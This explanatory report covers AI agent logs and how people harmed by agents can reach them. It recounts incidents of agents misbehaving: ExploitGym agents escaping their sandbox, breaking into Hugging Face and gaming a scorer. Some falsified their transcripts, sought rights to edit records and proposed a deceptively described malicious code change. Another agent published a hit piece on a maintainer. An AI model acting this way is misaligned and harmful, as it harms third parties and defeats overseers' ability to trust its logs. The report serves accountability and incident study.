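# Access to AI agent activity logs by people harmed by agent actions

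## What an agent's log records and who can normally read it

An AI agent is a system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as email, a browser or a command line. Businesses use agents to write software, answer customers, change bookings and sort job applications. The software that runs an agent normally keeps a log, a time-ordered record of the instructions the agent received, its reasoning text (the written steps a model produces before it acts), its requests to outside programs, the results of those requests and any approvals that people gave. If the agent harms someone, the log is usually the best evidence of how it happened.

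The person harmed is often not the person who was using the agent. An agent working for one traveller can cancel another traveller's ticket. An agent working for an employer can turn down an applicant who did not know that software was reading the application. Here, "injured person" means a person or organisation harmed by an agent that was not acting for them. An injured person has no login to the agent's system and often no contract with the businesses that run it and hold its log.

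Several businesses are usually involved in running an agent. The provider develops the system and supplies it under its own name. The deployer, such as an employer or a bank, uses the agent under its own authority. Often a third company supplies the language model that the agent calls to choose each step. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of the public documentation of 30 widely used agents, found that only the leading AI companies and Chinese developers ran their own models, while most agents relied on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families. One business can fill more than one role, as OpenAI does when it sells an agent built on its own model. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) points out that the user who requested a task, the software that chooses an action, the system that holds the passwords and the service that receives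 the request may all be separate, and each may keep its own records.

The EU AI Act requires automatic logging in high-risk systems, such as those used for recruitment and credit scoring. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) notes, however, that the Act sets no format for the log of an agent's session. A log's contents therefore depend mostly on how the provider built the system and how the deployer set it up.

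### The agent loop and the entries it leaves

An agent works in a loop. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes the loop in the documentation for its Agent SDK, a kit that other businesses use to build agents. The software sends the model a prompt, along with standing instructions, a list of available tools and the history so far. The model responds with text, tool calls or both. A tool call is a request for an outside program to do something, such as send an email or change a database entry. The surrounding software, not the model, carries out the request and returns the result to the model as new input. The loop repeats until the model gives a response with no tool calls. A simple question may take two or three passes, while a complicated task may take dozens of tool calls.

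Each stage produces a message, and the messages saved in order make up the core of the log. Here is an invented extract from an agent that handles job applications, covering one uneventful pass through the loop:

| Time | Entry | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 14:02:11 | Instruction | Standing prompt, version 12: invite applicants who hold the required degree; ask a recruiter before sending any email |
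| 14:02:14 | Reasoning text | Certificate matches the CV. Applicant 2231 meets the degree requirement. Next step is an invitation. |
| 14:02:15 | Tool call 0417 | send_email; to: applicant 2231; text: "We would like to invite you to an interview" |
| 14:02:52 | Approval 0417 | Approved by recruiter M. Lind |
| 14:02:53 | Result 0417 | Sent; message number 88213 |
| 14:02:55 | Final output | Applicant 2231 invited |

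The call number links the request to its approval and its result, and the message number links all three to an email that exists outside the system. A reader can reconstruct almost the whole event from these six lines.

Many logs record less than this. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, publishes common rules for monitoring data. In April 2026, its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, still marked as under development, advised toolmakers to leave out instructions, inputs and outputs unless the operator opts in, because such content is sensitive and often large. The conventions recommend recording a tool's name and call number, but make the call's arguments and result optional. They have no standard operation for a human approval, though an operator can define its own. Under those defaults, the extract would show roughly that the agent used a tool named send_email at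 14:02:15, under number 0417, and that no error followed, but it would omit the recipient and the wording.

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes the same defect in a database query. The log shows that the agent made a call but omits the query and the data returned. In the paper's terms, such an action would be covered but not recoverable. The difference matters to an injured person because a deployer can truthfully report that it logged every action and still be unable to produce the sentence that caused the harm.

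A model can only take in a limited amount of text at once. When a long session nears that limit, Anthropic's kit replaces the older messages with a summary, which may omit specific instructions from early in the session. The operator can set the kit to archive the full transcript first. Agents also hand parts of a task to helper agents, which return only their final answer, so the main agent's messages may show a conclusion without the steps that led to it.

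### The layers of record and their holders

"The log" is convenient shorthand, but the record of one agent action normally lies in several places.

| Layer | Usual holder | Who can normally open it |
|---|---|---|
| Deployer's instructions | Deployer, and the provider if it hosts the system | Deployer's administrators; provider's engineers |
| Reasoning text | Whoever runs the agent software, often only as a summary; the full text stays within the model company's reach | Deployer or provider for the summary; model company for the rest |
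| Tool calls and results | Whoever runs the agent software | Deployer's administrators; provider's engineers; sometimes the user |
| Human approvals | Deployer, or the provider's hosted system | Deployer's administrators |
| Service logs | Model company | Its authorised staff |
| Logs of outside systems | Owner of each system | That owner |

An agent's instructions rarely come from one author. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) distinguishes the system prompt, which a developer writes and the software includes by default in every use, from the user's own prompt. In a commercial product, the deployer may add its own rules between the two. If the provider treats its part as a trade secret, the deployer cannot show anyone the full instructions.

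Reasoning text is the part of the log that deployers are least likely to hold in full. According to *Thinking*, a page in Anthropic's developer documentation, no setting returns the model's raw chain of thought. Customers can request a summary, which a different model writes. By default, recent Claude models return an empty field and an encrypted copy of the reasoning. Anthropic's server decrypts that copy when the customer sends it back to continue the conversation. A deployer can therefore store the reasoning without being able to read it. How far such text reflects the real cause of an action is a separate problem.

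Tool calls and results are stored where the agent software runs. Anthropic's kit writes the transcript to local disk first and can copy it to storage that the operator chooses. That disk belongs to the deployer if it runs the software itself. If the deployer rents a hosted product, the disk is probably the provider's, and the deployer sees only what the provider's screens display. Of the 30 agents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, ten gave detailed traces of actions with visible reasoning, and six showed summarised reasoning without detailed tool traces. Twelve offered no usage monitoring, or only a notice when the user reached a limit. For many of the agents sold to businesses, the index could not determine whether a customer could monitor a single run. The index relies on public information, so paying customers may get more than it reports.

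An agent asks for approval only if someone has configured it to. The operator of an agent built on Anthropic's kit can require a person's consent before a tool runs, approve certain tools in advance, or bypass the checks. Once deployed, six of the agents in the *Index* could run on a trigger such as a new email, with no person involved during the task. Where people do approve actions, a standard from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, calls for a log of who approved, when, with what parameters and with what outcome. Nian and colleagues report that current tools often miss approvals, retries and handoffs between agents. In their example, a policy check blocks an agent's first email, and the agent then rewrites the message and gets a person's approval on the second attempt. A log that holds only the sent email and the approval would not show that the first attempt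 was blocked.

The model company keeps its own service logs, mainly to detect abuse. OpenAI states in its developer documentation that these logs may contain prompts and responses, and that it keeps them for up to 30 days by default, or longer if required by law or reasonably necessary to protect its services or others from harm. Some features also store working data until the customer deletes it. Approved customers can have their content left out of the abuse logs. A customer that wants OpenAI to store its data in Europe must accept one of four retention arrangements. Two keep nearly all content out of the abuse logs, and the other two let OpenAI retain some or all of it under restrictions. If a European deployer chose local storage to protect people's privacy, the model company may therefore hold very little for an injured person to find.

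The last layer consists of logs from the systems the agent touched, such as a mail server, an applicant database or a university's register of degrees. The owners of these systems log requests for their own reasons and set their own retention periods. OpenAI, for instance, warns that data sent to an outside tool server falls under that server's retention policy. These logs don't show why the agent acted, but they are valuable because the deployer usually cannot edit them and the injured person sometimes owns one. For example, a company whose website an agent damaged has its own server logs, and the recipient of a harmful email has the email.

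### How an injured person differs from a user

A user can often open a session's history, read the steps and export a copy. The user also knows that the session took place. Ezell and colleagues note that when a user of OpenAI's products reports a problem, the report can include the conversation's identifier, which OpenAI can use to find the matching logs.

An injured person has none of this and may not even know that an agent was involved. In the *Index*, 21 of the 30 agents had no documented practice of disclosing by default that they were AI, and the platforms sold to businesses generally left disclosure to the customer. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) describes people who can see the harm but cannot identify the account or session behind it, although the model company may hold session logs tied to that account.

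Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, point out that an operator can hold a complete technical trace while the affected person has no notice of the action, no identifier for it and no way to get a correction. They examined 63 public documents about agents, 46 of them research papers. Records of the agent's actions were clearly visible in 37. A way for someone to challenge an action and obtain review was clearly visible in only one, which dealt with contestable AI in general. One person did most of the coding, the sample was hand-picked, and companies may have complaint procedures that they do not publish. Still, sampling alone is unlikely to explain a gap of 37 to 1.

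Shi and DiFranzo propose separate views of one underlying record, linked by a common action identifier, because a full trace can expose other people's data and the operator's confidential methods. Developers would see the detailed trajectory, while an affected person would see only the action that involved them, the authority claimed for it, the organisation responsible and how to seek a remedy. Nothing in their sample suggests that a view for affected people is common.

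### A recruitment agent and a rejected applicant

Suppose an employer in the EU uses an agent to screen job applications. The agent runs on a vendor's software and calls a model company's service. On 10 January 2028, the agent wrongly records that an applicant faked a degree, rejects the applicant and sends a warning to a staffing agency. The applicant learns of this on 20 May 2028. The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems cover recruitment and already applied when the vendor first put the system on the market.

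The employer is the deployer, the vendor is the provider and the applicant is the injured person. The staffing agency is an outsider that happens to hold a copy of the warning. The applicant cannot open any of the relevant log entries, though an administrator at the employer could perhaps do so in a few minutes. The applicant is also late, through no fault of their own, because 131 days have passed. If the model company deletes its service logs after 30 days, as OpenAI does by default, its copy was gone by 9 February.

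The applicant needs four things from the log:

- What was done. The false entry, the rejection and the warning are probably separate tool calls, each with its own time and result. The applicant needs the exact words of the warning, and needs to know whether it went to anyone besides the agency.
- On whose instruction. The vendor may have built in a rule about suspicious degrees, the employer may have added one, or a recruiter may have typed a request that morning. It is also possible that nobody at either company gave the instruction, and that the agent followed text hidden in a document it was reading, an attack known as prompt injection.
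- On what information. A register may have returned no match because of a misspelt name, or the agent may have opened another person's file. The results of the tool calls would show this, provided that the system kept them.
- Whether a person approved it, and if so who, when, and whether that person saw the underlying evidence or only the agent's summary of it.

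## A real case followed through, the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

In July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, had most of the same questions as the rejected applicant. Unknown agents had broken into its systems, and it needed to find out what they had done, on whose instruction and why. It was much better placed to answer these questions than the applicant, because it had its own server logs, engineers who could read them and outside forensic specialists. But it did not learn whose agents they were until the business that ran them got in touch.

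That business was OpenAI, which was running ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. It had switched off some safeguards to measure its models' full capabilities. The agents got out of their isolated test environment and used exposed passwords and software flaws to reach Hugging Face's production systems. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents compromised those systems on 11–13 July and downloaded four private code repositories, among other material. Hugging Face found that the agents had also opened five customer datasets, all apparently connected with the test.

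OpenAI had built the models and launched the test, so it was the provider, deployer and model company, and it held the agents' instructions, reasoning text and tool calls. Having those records in one business makes the case easy in principle, but other evidence was scattered across companies that had nothing to do with the test. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, later read part of the evidence OpenAI held.

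| Record | Where it lay | Who is known to have read it |
|---|---|---|
| Platform logs | Hugging Face's servers | Hugging Face |
| Agent logs left on an outside machine | A cloud machine rented by an unrelated customer of the company Modal | Hugging Face |
| Files the agents stored | A user's account at a storage service that OpenAI does not name | OpenAI |
| Messages between agents | OpenAI's internal software server | OpenAI, METR and Redwood |
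| Full transcripts with reasoning text | OpenAI | OpenAI; METR and Redwood for about 1,300 of them |
| Fragments of the agents' scripts | Behind public short links | Outside researchers, from September |

### How two investigations turned out to be one

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) appeared on 16 July, three days after the company had shut the agents out. It described a swarm of automated agents carrying out many thousands of actions. Hugging Face did not know which model the agents used, or whether it was a commercial model with its safeguards defeated or one that anyone can download. The company had reported the break-in to law enforcement.

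OpenAI had the agents' logs all along but had missed earlier chances to look at them and had not connected them with any harm outside the company. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged odd network activity in its research systems, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were leaving one another messages on an internal server. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. After an outage on 4 July, responders found that agents had gained administrator rights over the same server. They took the server offline and fixed the flaw they had found, and the tests resumed on 7 July. OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for incident response did not see the significance of the messages at the time, and concedes that some early signals could have prompted a faster response. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face's disclosure, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face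 as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's own data.

A new alert on 19 July led OpenAI's staff to trace the agents' activity to an account at an outside storage service, which the technical report calls "Organization 1". Among the files preserved from that account, they found credentials (passwords or keys) for Hugging Face's systems. On 20 July they asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two while responding to the break-in, and that its investigators had come across the same Organization 1 account and the hostname of an OpenAI server (the name that identifies a machine on a network). OpenAI told the public the next day. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) says the best detail of the story is that OpenAI discovered its own responsibility by asking Hugging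 Face to cancel credentials that it had already cancelled.

Some of these matches are stronger evidence than others. The agents had found 14 Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset, where any other intruder could also have found them, and OpenAI's report treats the matching credentials only as a sign that the two companies might be investigating the same incident. The storage account is better evidence because both companies found it and it held material from the attack, although its password had also leaked earlier. The hostname is the strongest evidence of the three because it belonged to OpenAI's own machine.

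Neither company could have made the connection from its own records alone. Hugging Face had traces of the agents but couldn't identify their operator, and OpenAI, which ran them, didn't know where they had been. The companies compared records four days after the disclosure because Hugging Face had published quickly and OpenAI had contacted it for a different reason. The applicant, who learns of the harm after 131 days, can't count on either. The applicant's closest equivalent to a hostname is probably the sender's address and message number on the warning that the staffing agency received.

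### What Hugging Face rebuilt without OpenAI's logs

Hugging Face followed with a detailed timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. The security writer Bruce Schneier quotes its summary in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). According to that summary, the company recovered about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July and grouped them into some 6,280 clusters.

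The reconstruction depended on some of the agents' own logs, which Hugging Face's responders were lucky to retrieve while working to stop the intrusion. The agents had taken over a sandbox, an isolated cloud machine, that a customer of Modal had rented, and they left the logs there while running the campaign from it. The responders used these logs to work out which commands the agents had run and which test answers they had submitted. They then checked Hugging Face's own platform logs to see which of the attempted actions had reached the server. The agents had encrypted much of their material, and Hugging Face deciphered most of it. If the agents had worked only from OpenAI's machines, Hugging Face would have had only its platform logs. The figure of 17,600 counts only what the company could recover, so the true total may be higher.

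No person could read that much in a few days, so Hugging Face used language models. It first tried leading commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the material was full of real attack commands and the filters could not tell a victim from an attacker. The company then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one whose files anyone can download and run), on its own computers. The analysis took hours, and the company says it would normally take days. Running the model itself also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from being sent outside the company. A commercial chatbot would probably also refuse an injured person's request to read a log like this.

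METR and Redwood's investigators ran into the same filters a few weeks later, but they were working at OpenAI's offices, and OpenAI gave them a version of its model without the cybersecurity filters. They describe that access as crucial to their work. Hugging Face, the victim of the attack, had to find its own workaround.

Hugging Face could establish in some detail what the agents did, but it was less certain why. In its timeline, the company inferred that the agents were trying to cheat on the test by stealing the solutions, and it made clear that this was an inference. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, had the agents' reasoning text and reached a somewhat different conclusion. Many agents already had a way to produce the right answers, and seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the automated scorer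 worked so that they could make a cheat look legitimate. Hugging Face's timeline refers mostly to "the agent", whereas the transcripts show that about 700 agents took part.

The transcripts also contain evidence of who gave the instructions. In its prompts, OpenAI told each agent to use one specified weakness in its assigned target and no other approach, and the investigators saw no sign that a person had ordered an attack on Hugging Face. But many agents received assignments from other agents through the improvised message board and may have treated them as instructions. Hugging Face could hardly have worked this out from server logs, and it might matter a great deal in a lawsuit.

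Part of the record of the agents' activity was publicly accessible. A group of outside researchers published Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* on 25 September. The work began when three people at a startup called Parse learned on 11 September that OpenAI's agents had tried to use their product in June. While investigating, they found fragments of the agents' scripts behind links on a public link-shortening service, and over two weeks they reassembled more than 80,000 pieces of attack code. Hugging Face confirmed that the code matched what it had found in July. It said the pieces duplicated material it already had, but it had not known about the list of links, which had been open to anyone for over two months. The researchers removed credentials, personal data and details of Hugging Face's infrastructure before releasing the dataset.

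### The terms on which METR and Redwood read OpenAI's records

OpenAI agreed to the outside investigation on 29 July, nine days after it made the connection. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood spent six days on OpenAI's premises. The company had planned for two days but invited them back twice in August after they raised questions about gaps in the data. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, a benefit they value at roughly $400,000.

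The investigators received about 1,300 transcripts, each containing the actions and raw reasoning text from one agent's run, and a copy of the message board containing more than 70,000 messages and files. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They could ask OpenAI for more data but could not search its systems themselves. Nor could they question the research model that had carried out most of the attack, because OpenAI had cut off access to it.

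At first OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. That method can leave out agents that nobody suspects. On the last visit OpenAI added an overlapping set of 1,196, chosen by a simple search for any agent that had interacted with the message board. To check for gaps, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each one to the transcript of the agent that wrote it. They concluded that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Most of the transcripts still lacked small parts, and none gave the time of each action. OpenAI told the investigators that it could not restore those times within the available time and computing budget, so they estimated the times and checked their estimates against exact times for 20 tool calls.

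OpenAI also set the scope, limiting it to the period 26 June–13 July and to seven questions about the models, their prompts, what the agents did and why. OpenAI itself had asked for one of the questions, which was whether ExploitGym's design had contributed to the behaviour. The agreement excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned repairs. It also excluded whether agents had used the same message board to attack anyone besides Hugging Face. Another company that suspected an intrusion in the same week would therefore learn very little from the investigators' report.

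The investigators saw one transcript from before OpenAI switched to a fresh server on 6 July, and otherwise had to rely on OpenAI's account of that earliest part of the period. OpenAI told them that the switch had erased the earlier messages and that nothing critical was missing from the interval. OpenAI states in its own report that it preserved the old server's storage on 5 July. Both statements can be true if a copy exists outside the live system.

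The investigators could describe the scope and terms of their work in broad outline, but OpenAI could redact anything else that was not already public. It limited them to thirty direct quotations of reasoning text, compared with more than a hundred in their private report, and they paraphrased some of the rest. As a safeguard, the published report opens by stating whether OpenAI removed anything important without an agreed description of the gap. The investigators wrote that, except where they noted it, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions. Readers still have to trust the investigators' judgement of what was important, but the statement rules out any undisclosed redaction that they thought serious.

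Wijk and colleagues defend the arrangement and call the exercise an excellent precedent. They argue that it is very valuable to bring in independent researchers early, while a company's own understanding is still changing, and they credit OpenAI with sharing broader data when they asked for it. They also acknowledge that METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and that they knew a harsh report might discourage other developers from letting investigators in. They write that this affected judgement calls during drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. Investigators rarely admit this, and a lawyer for an injured person would probably quote it.

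On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR, for a first phase of embedded evaluations. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI, welcomes the step because OpenAI took it voluntarily, and he thinks the assessors were well chosen. But he objects that the agreements fall short of a pledge by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to give embedded evaluators the same access as employees. The July investigation illustrates why the level of access matters, since an employee could presumably have searched for the missing transcripts, while the investigators had to notice that something was missing and then ask for it.

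### Falsified entries and credulous readers

Wijk and colleagues found clear signs that the agents had falsified parts of the evidence in 96 transcripts, about 7% of those they evaluated. The falsified parts show a different tool call from the one the agent ran, or a result that the recorded command did not produce. Every case they found was a small and obvious test of the technique. They found none in which an agent had used it at length to hide something.

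The agents' reasoning text suggests they wanted to fool an automated scorer that they expected to read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating. OpenAI ran no such check. The investigators did not see any agent reasoning about deceiving a human reader, but a log falsified to fool a scorer can also mislead a court.

The 7% figure is probably too low, because the investigators' automated search missed some cases they knew about from elsewhere, and more skilful falsification would be harder to see. They doubt that they missed much skilful falsification, because they would expect to find some half-successful attempts between the crude tests and a perfect forgery, and they found none. This argument is reasonable but not proof. Many agents also wanted to change entries after the event. The investigators did not see any succeed, but they could not rule it out, because agents had gained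 administrator rights over the server that held the messages by 19 July, and OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July. Hugging Face's platform logs offered an outside check on what the agents did there, but there was no comparable check on what they did inside OpenAI.

Reading the transcripts also caused problems. Many were millions of tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that models process), so the investigators gave most of the reading to agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, but one overlooked a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

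More troubling, the reading agents often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. In one episode, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face code repository, with a description that made the change look harmless. The reading agent's summary did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked a second reading agent to review the episode, it suggested that the first might have overstated the concern, because the other agents on the message board had approved the change. Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that the model was deliberately misleading them, though they saw no specific case of it lying. They think a careful person with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but that nobody could have covered the material in six days without AI.

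Anyone who relies on an AI-written summary of a log faces the same risk. If the employer in the recruitment example gives the applicant a summary that its own software produced, the summary may well repeat the screening agent's mistaken conclusion that the degree was fake.

### What the people affected received

The sources found for this report don't show whether Hugging Face, or anyone else affected by the agents, received OpenAI's transcripts. OpenAI says it worked with affected companies, including Hugging Face and JFrog, which makes the software the agents misused as a message board. It sent JFrog details of the flaws and helped reproduce them. The documented exchange with Hugging Face consists of the credentials, the hostname and the account name.

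Some indirect evidence suggests that Hugging Face did not have the transcripts in July. Its timeline, published a week after OpenAI made contact, is based on logs that Hugging Face had recovered itself. The timeline refers readers to OpenAI's public blog post for the events inside OpenAI. The two companies may have shared more later, or in confidence.

The intrusion also affected Modal's customer, who had lost control of a machine, and someone at Organization 1, who had an account full of stolen material. OpenAI's report names neither of them, so they could not be sure it described them unless OpenAI or their service had told them privately.

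State officials have tried to compel OpenAI to preserve and produce evidence. On 4 August the attorneys general of 15 states sent OpenAI a letter, issued by Iowa Attorney General Brenna Bird (Iowa Attorney General, 2026), that describes the escape from the test environment and the attack that followed. According to KQ2's *OpenAI subpoenaed by Alabama attorney general over Hugging Face hack* (2026), the states demanded that OpenAI preserve its records of the incident. On 24 August the Alabama Attorney General (2026) issued a subpoena, a legal order to produce evidence, relying on the state's consumer-protection law.

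In the subpoena, Alabama asks for records of the models' behaviour and an account of all the damage. The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI* reports that two of the sixteen requests concern other incidents, including any unauthorised intrusion by an OpenAI model into someone else's computers. The METR and Redwood investigation had to leave such incidents out. OpenAI told CNN that it would give a technical report to the relevant authorities and publish its findings, but that report would be the company's own account, and Alabama had asked for the underlying records. No source found shows whether OpenAI has handed them over. If it has, they went to the attorney general, and Hugging Face would still have to ask for its own copy.

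## Finding out whose agent it was and who holds the records

An injured person usually starts with a few traces, such as an email, an account name or some lines in a server log. These mostly lead to a company that may know who its customer was, and the injured person must then persuade or compel it to say. Even Hugging Face, which had the hostname of an OpenAI server, learned whose agents had attacked it only when OpenAI got in touch.

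### What each trace can identify

| Trace | What it can identify | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Email with full headers | The sending domain and the mail service that carried the message | Who controlled the mailbox, and whether a person or an agent wrote the text |
| Account name | The platform, and the account's public history | The person behind the account |
| User-agent string (a program's description of itself in a web request) | The software, if the description is honest | Whether it is honest |
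| Network address | The company that holds the address, often a cloud provider | Which customer was using it at that moment |
| Timestamp | Which entries in two companies' logs belong together | Identity, unless another record supplies it |
| Own system logs | What someone requested, when and under which login | Whether the login's owner or an agent was acting |

*Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026) points out that any program can copy another's user-agent string. Cloud customers share network addresses and pass them on, so a cloud provider can name the customer behind an address only if it knows the exact time of the request, including the time zone. An injured person should keep the original email, because a screenshot or forwarded copy usually loses the headers, which record the address and time.

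Even a login can point to the wrong actor. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops standards for logging in, warns that when an agent uses a person's credentials, every log shows its actions as that person's. Its members report that private equity firms have connected AI assistants to their email and document systems. *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026), a briefing for public services and businesses, describes a similar problem in consumer services, where what looks like an ordinary logged-in customer may be software. The login still gives the injured person someone to contact, but that person may truthfully say they did not take the action.

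### Proposals for agent identifiers

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell et al., 2024) proposes that agents carry identifiers. An identifier is a mark on something the agent sends out, such as a header in a web request, that shows the recipient that an agent is involved and perhaps which one. It could point to an "agent card" describing the underlying system, the particular copy of the agent and its permissions, and the people and companies behind it. In the paper's example, a regulator receives reports of an agent running financial scams, matches the identifier in the transactions to the card, and asks the deployer to investigate or shut the agent down.

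The card raises a privacy problem because a record of an agent's activity can amount to a record of its user's. Chan and colleagues suggested that investigators get identifying details only if they show a compelling need or an independent adjudicator approves. They also noted that people can download an agent and run it themselves, with no deployer to attach the identifier. They thought cloud companies might detect large deployments of this kind, but one agent on one rented machine would be hard to detect.

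An agent's identifier is of little use to an injured person unless it leads to somebody they can sue. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) uses the term "identity binding" for verifying a legal identity and then tying it to an agent or its actions. The identity could be disclosed only to authorised parties, for instance when someone needs it for legal action. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) argues that the naming systems then emerging could show that an agent was valid and could be located, but did not tie it to a liable human. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) says identifiers should distinguish between running copies of an agent, because otherwise nobody can attribute an action to one of several identical agents.

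China has gone furthest towards binding agents to people's identities. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) describes a national system that its builders, who wrote the paper, planned to launch in the third quarter of 2026. A person proves their identity once and then links each agent to it. The Ministry of Public Security knows who the person is but not which agents are theirs. The State Information Center, also a government body, holds the link between the agent and a pseudonym. Businesses that deal with the agent see neither agency's records. To identify the person behind an agent, a legal authority must compel both agencies to disclose their records.

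He and colleagues argue that an injured party has a remedy only if the action can be traced to a definite legal person, since one can "watch an anonymous actor in perfect detail and still have no defendant". They acknowledge that a state that can compel both agencies can unmask anyone, and that the registered person may be a front for someone else. The injured person would also depend on the authorities to do the tracing.

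The United States had no equivalent. In February 2026, NIST, the US standards agency, was still asking how businesses might identify agents on their own systems, in its concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026). PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) reported in August that the federal government lacked a unified identity system for agents across its agencies. Flanagan's *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (2026) described identifying agents as a recurring theme at the latest meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the internet.

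### What agents actually disclosed by 2026

Only seven of the 30 agents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* published stable user-agent strings and IP address ranges that a website could check. Six presented themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser on a home or local connection. One, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, signed its requests cryptographically.

Signing has spread since then through a protocol called Web Bot Auth. The agent's operator signs each request with a private key and publishes the matching public key on a web domain it controls. The website fetches the public key and checks the signature. An IETF working group adopted the protocol in September 2026. Rijo reports that by then Google was experimentally signing some of its agent's requests, and Amazon's agent-hosting service was signing browser traffic with its own key.

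The IETF's *HTTP Message Signatures for Bots* (2026) explains that a valid signature identifies the web address where the operator publishes its keys. It does not identify the customer. TinyFish quotes the working group's charter, which puts authenticating the end user out of scope, and notes that one key can serve thousands of unrelated people. A website owner whose site an agent damaged would therefore learn which agent company to ask, but would still need that company to look up the customer.

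The signature may also not prove which page the agent requested or what text it sent. It must cover the domain, but the operator can leave out the page, and it covers the text only if the agent adds a digest of it. Operators can also replace their keys and remove the old ones. A website owner who expects a dispute should save the request, its signature headers and a copy of the public key.

Operators have a reason not to identify their agents. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (2026) found that about one in five sites refused an agent that declared itself as AI, and that most of those sites stopped refusing it when it claimed to be a browser. Surapani and colleagues, who reviewed 89 sources, conclude that few documented deployments can reliably trace every consequential action to a person, keep it within what that person delegated, and let people contest it afterwards.

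### Scott Shambaugh and the agent with no known deployer

Scott Shambaugh helps maintain Matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. In February 2026, a GitHub account named crabby-rathbun proposed a small change to the code. Shambaugh rejected it, and the account responded with a link to a hostile article about him. Willison (2026) noted that the account's profile had a string of crustacean emoji, which suggested that it was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people can run on their own machines.

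Shambaugh had the agent's account name, its public blog and many timestamps, but he could not identify the deployer from them. In The Shamblog's series of posts *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, he describes compiling the account's GitHub activity, after a reader showed him how, and publishing the data. The account had been active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and the article about him appeared eight hours in. He considered this good evidence that an agent was acting autonomously. It is weaker evidence about who decided on the attack, because the deployer could have messaged the agent at any point in those hours.

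He also asked people running OpenClaw agents to check whether this one was theirs. Anyone claiming it could stay anonymous, but had to send him a unique key and then post the same key from one of the agent's accounts. This tests whether the person controls the account, but can't establish who they are.

The deployer came forward in mid-February, still anonymous, as The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* also reported. By the end, the following records were public:

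| Record | Who released it | How far others can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Activity on GitHub | Shambaugh, who compiled it | Against GitHub, while the account's pages remain |
| Account of the setup and of messages to the agent | The deployer | Hardly at all |
| SOUL.md, the file that set the agent's personality | The deployer, and the agent in a post of its own | The copies match, except that the agent's lacks the last few lines |
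| Prompts, reasoning text and full session history | Nobody | Not possible |

The matching copies of SOUL.md are weaker support than they seem, because both came from a system the deployer controlled. Shambaugh asked for the file's history, which could have shown whether the deployer or the agent wrote its more combative lines. He got only one version, and the deployer did not know when the line "Don't stand down" first appeared.

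The deployer denied ordering the attack or reading the article before it went up, and said they sent only short messages such as "respond how you want". Without the session history, Shambaugh could only estimate the odds, which The Shamblog gives as 75% that the agent wrote the article without the deployer directing or approving it, 20% that the deployer did direct or approve it, and 5% that a human was posing as an AI. The missing prompts would probably have settled the question, which could matter a good deal to a court deciding whether the deployer was malicious or careless.

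A court order to a model company might have recovered only some of the agent's records, because the deployer had switched between models from several companies so that none of them had a complete set. Shambaugh asked GitHub to leave the account up as a public record. He had found clues to the deployer's location but kept them to himself because he did not want to start a witch hunt.

### Amazon v. Perplexity and the user as the one who acts

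Knowing which company made an agent does not establish who acted through it. Perplexity sells a browser, Comet, whose Assistant can shop for users. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025, alleging that Comet entered customers' accounts with their permission but without Amazon's, and that it presented itself as Google Chrome. A district court barred Perplexity's agents from Amazon's systems in March 2026, but the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, vacated that order on 4 August.

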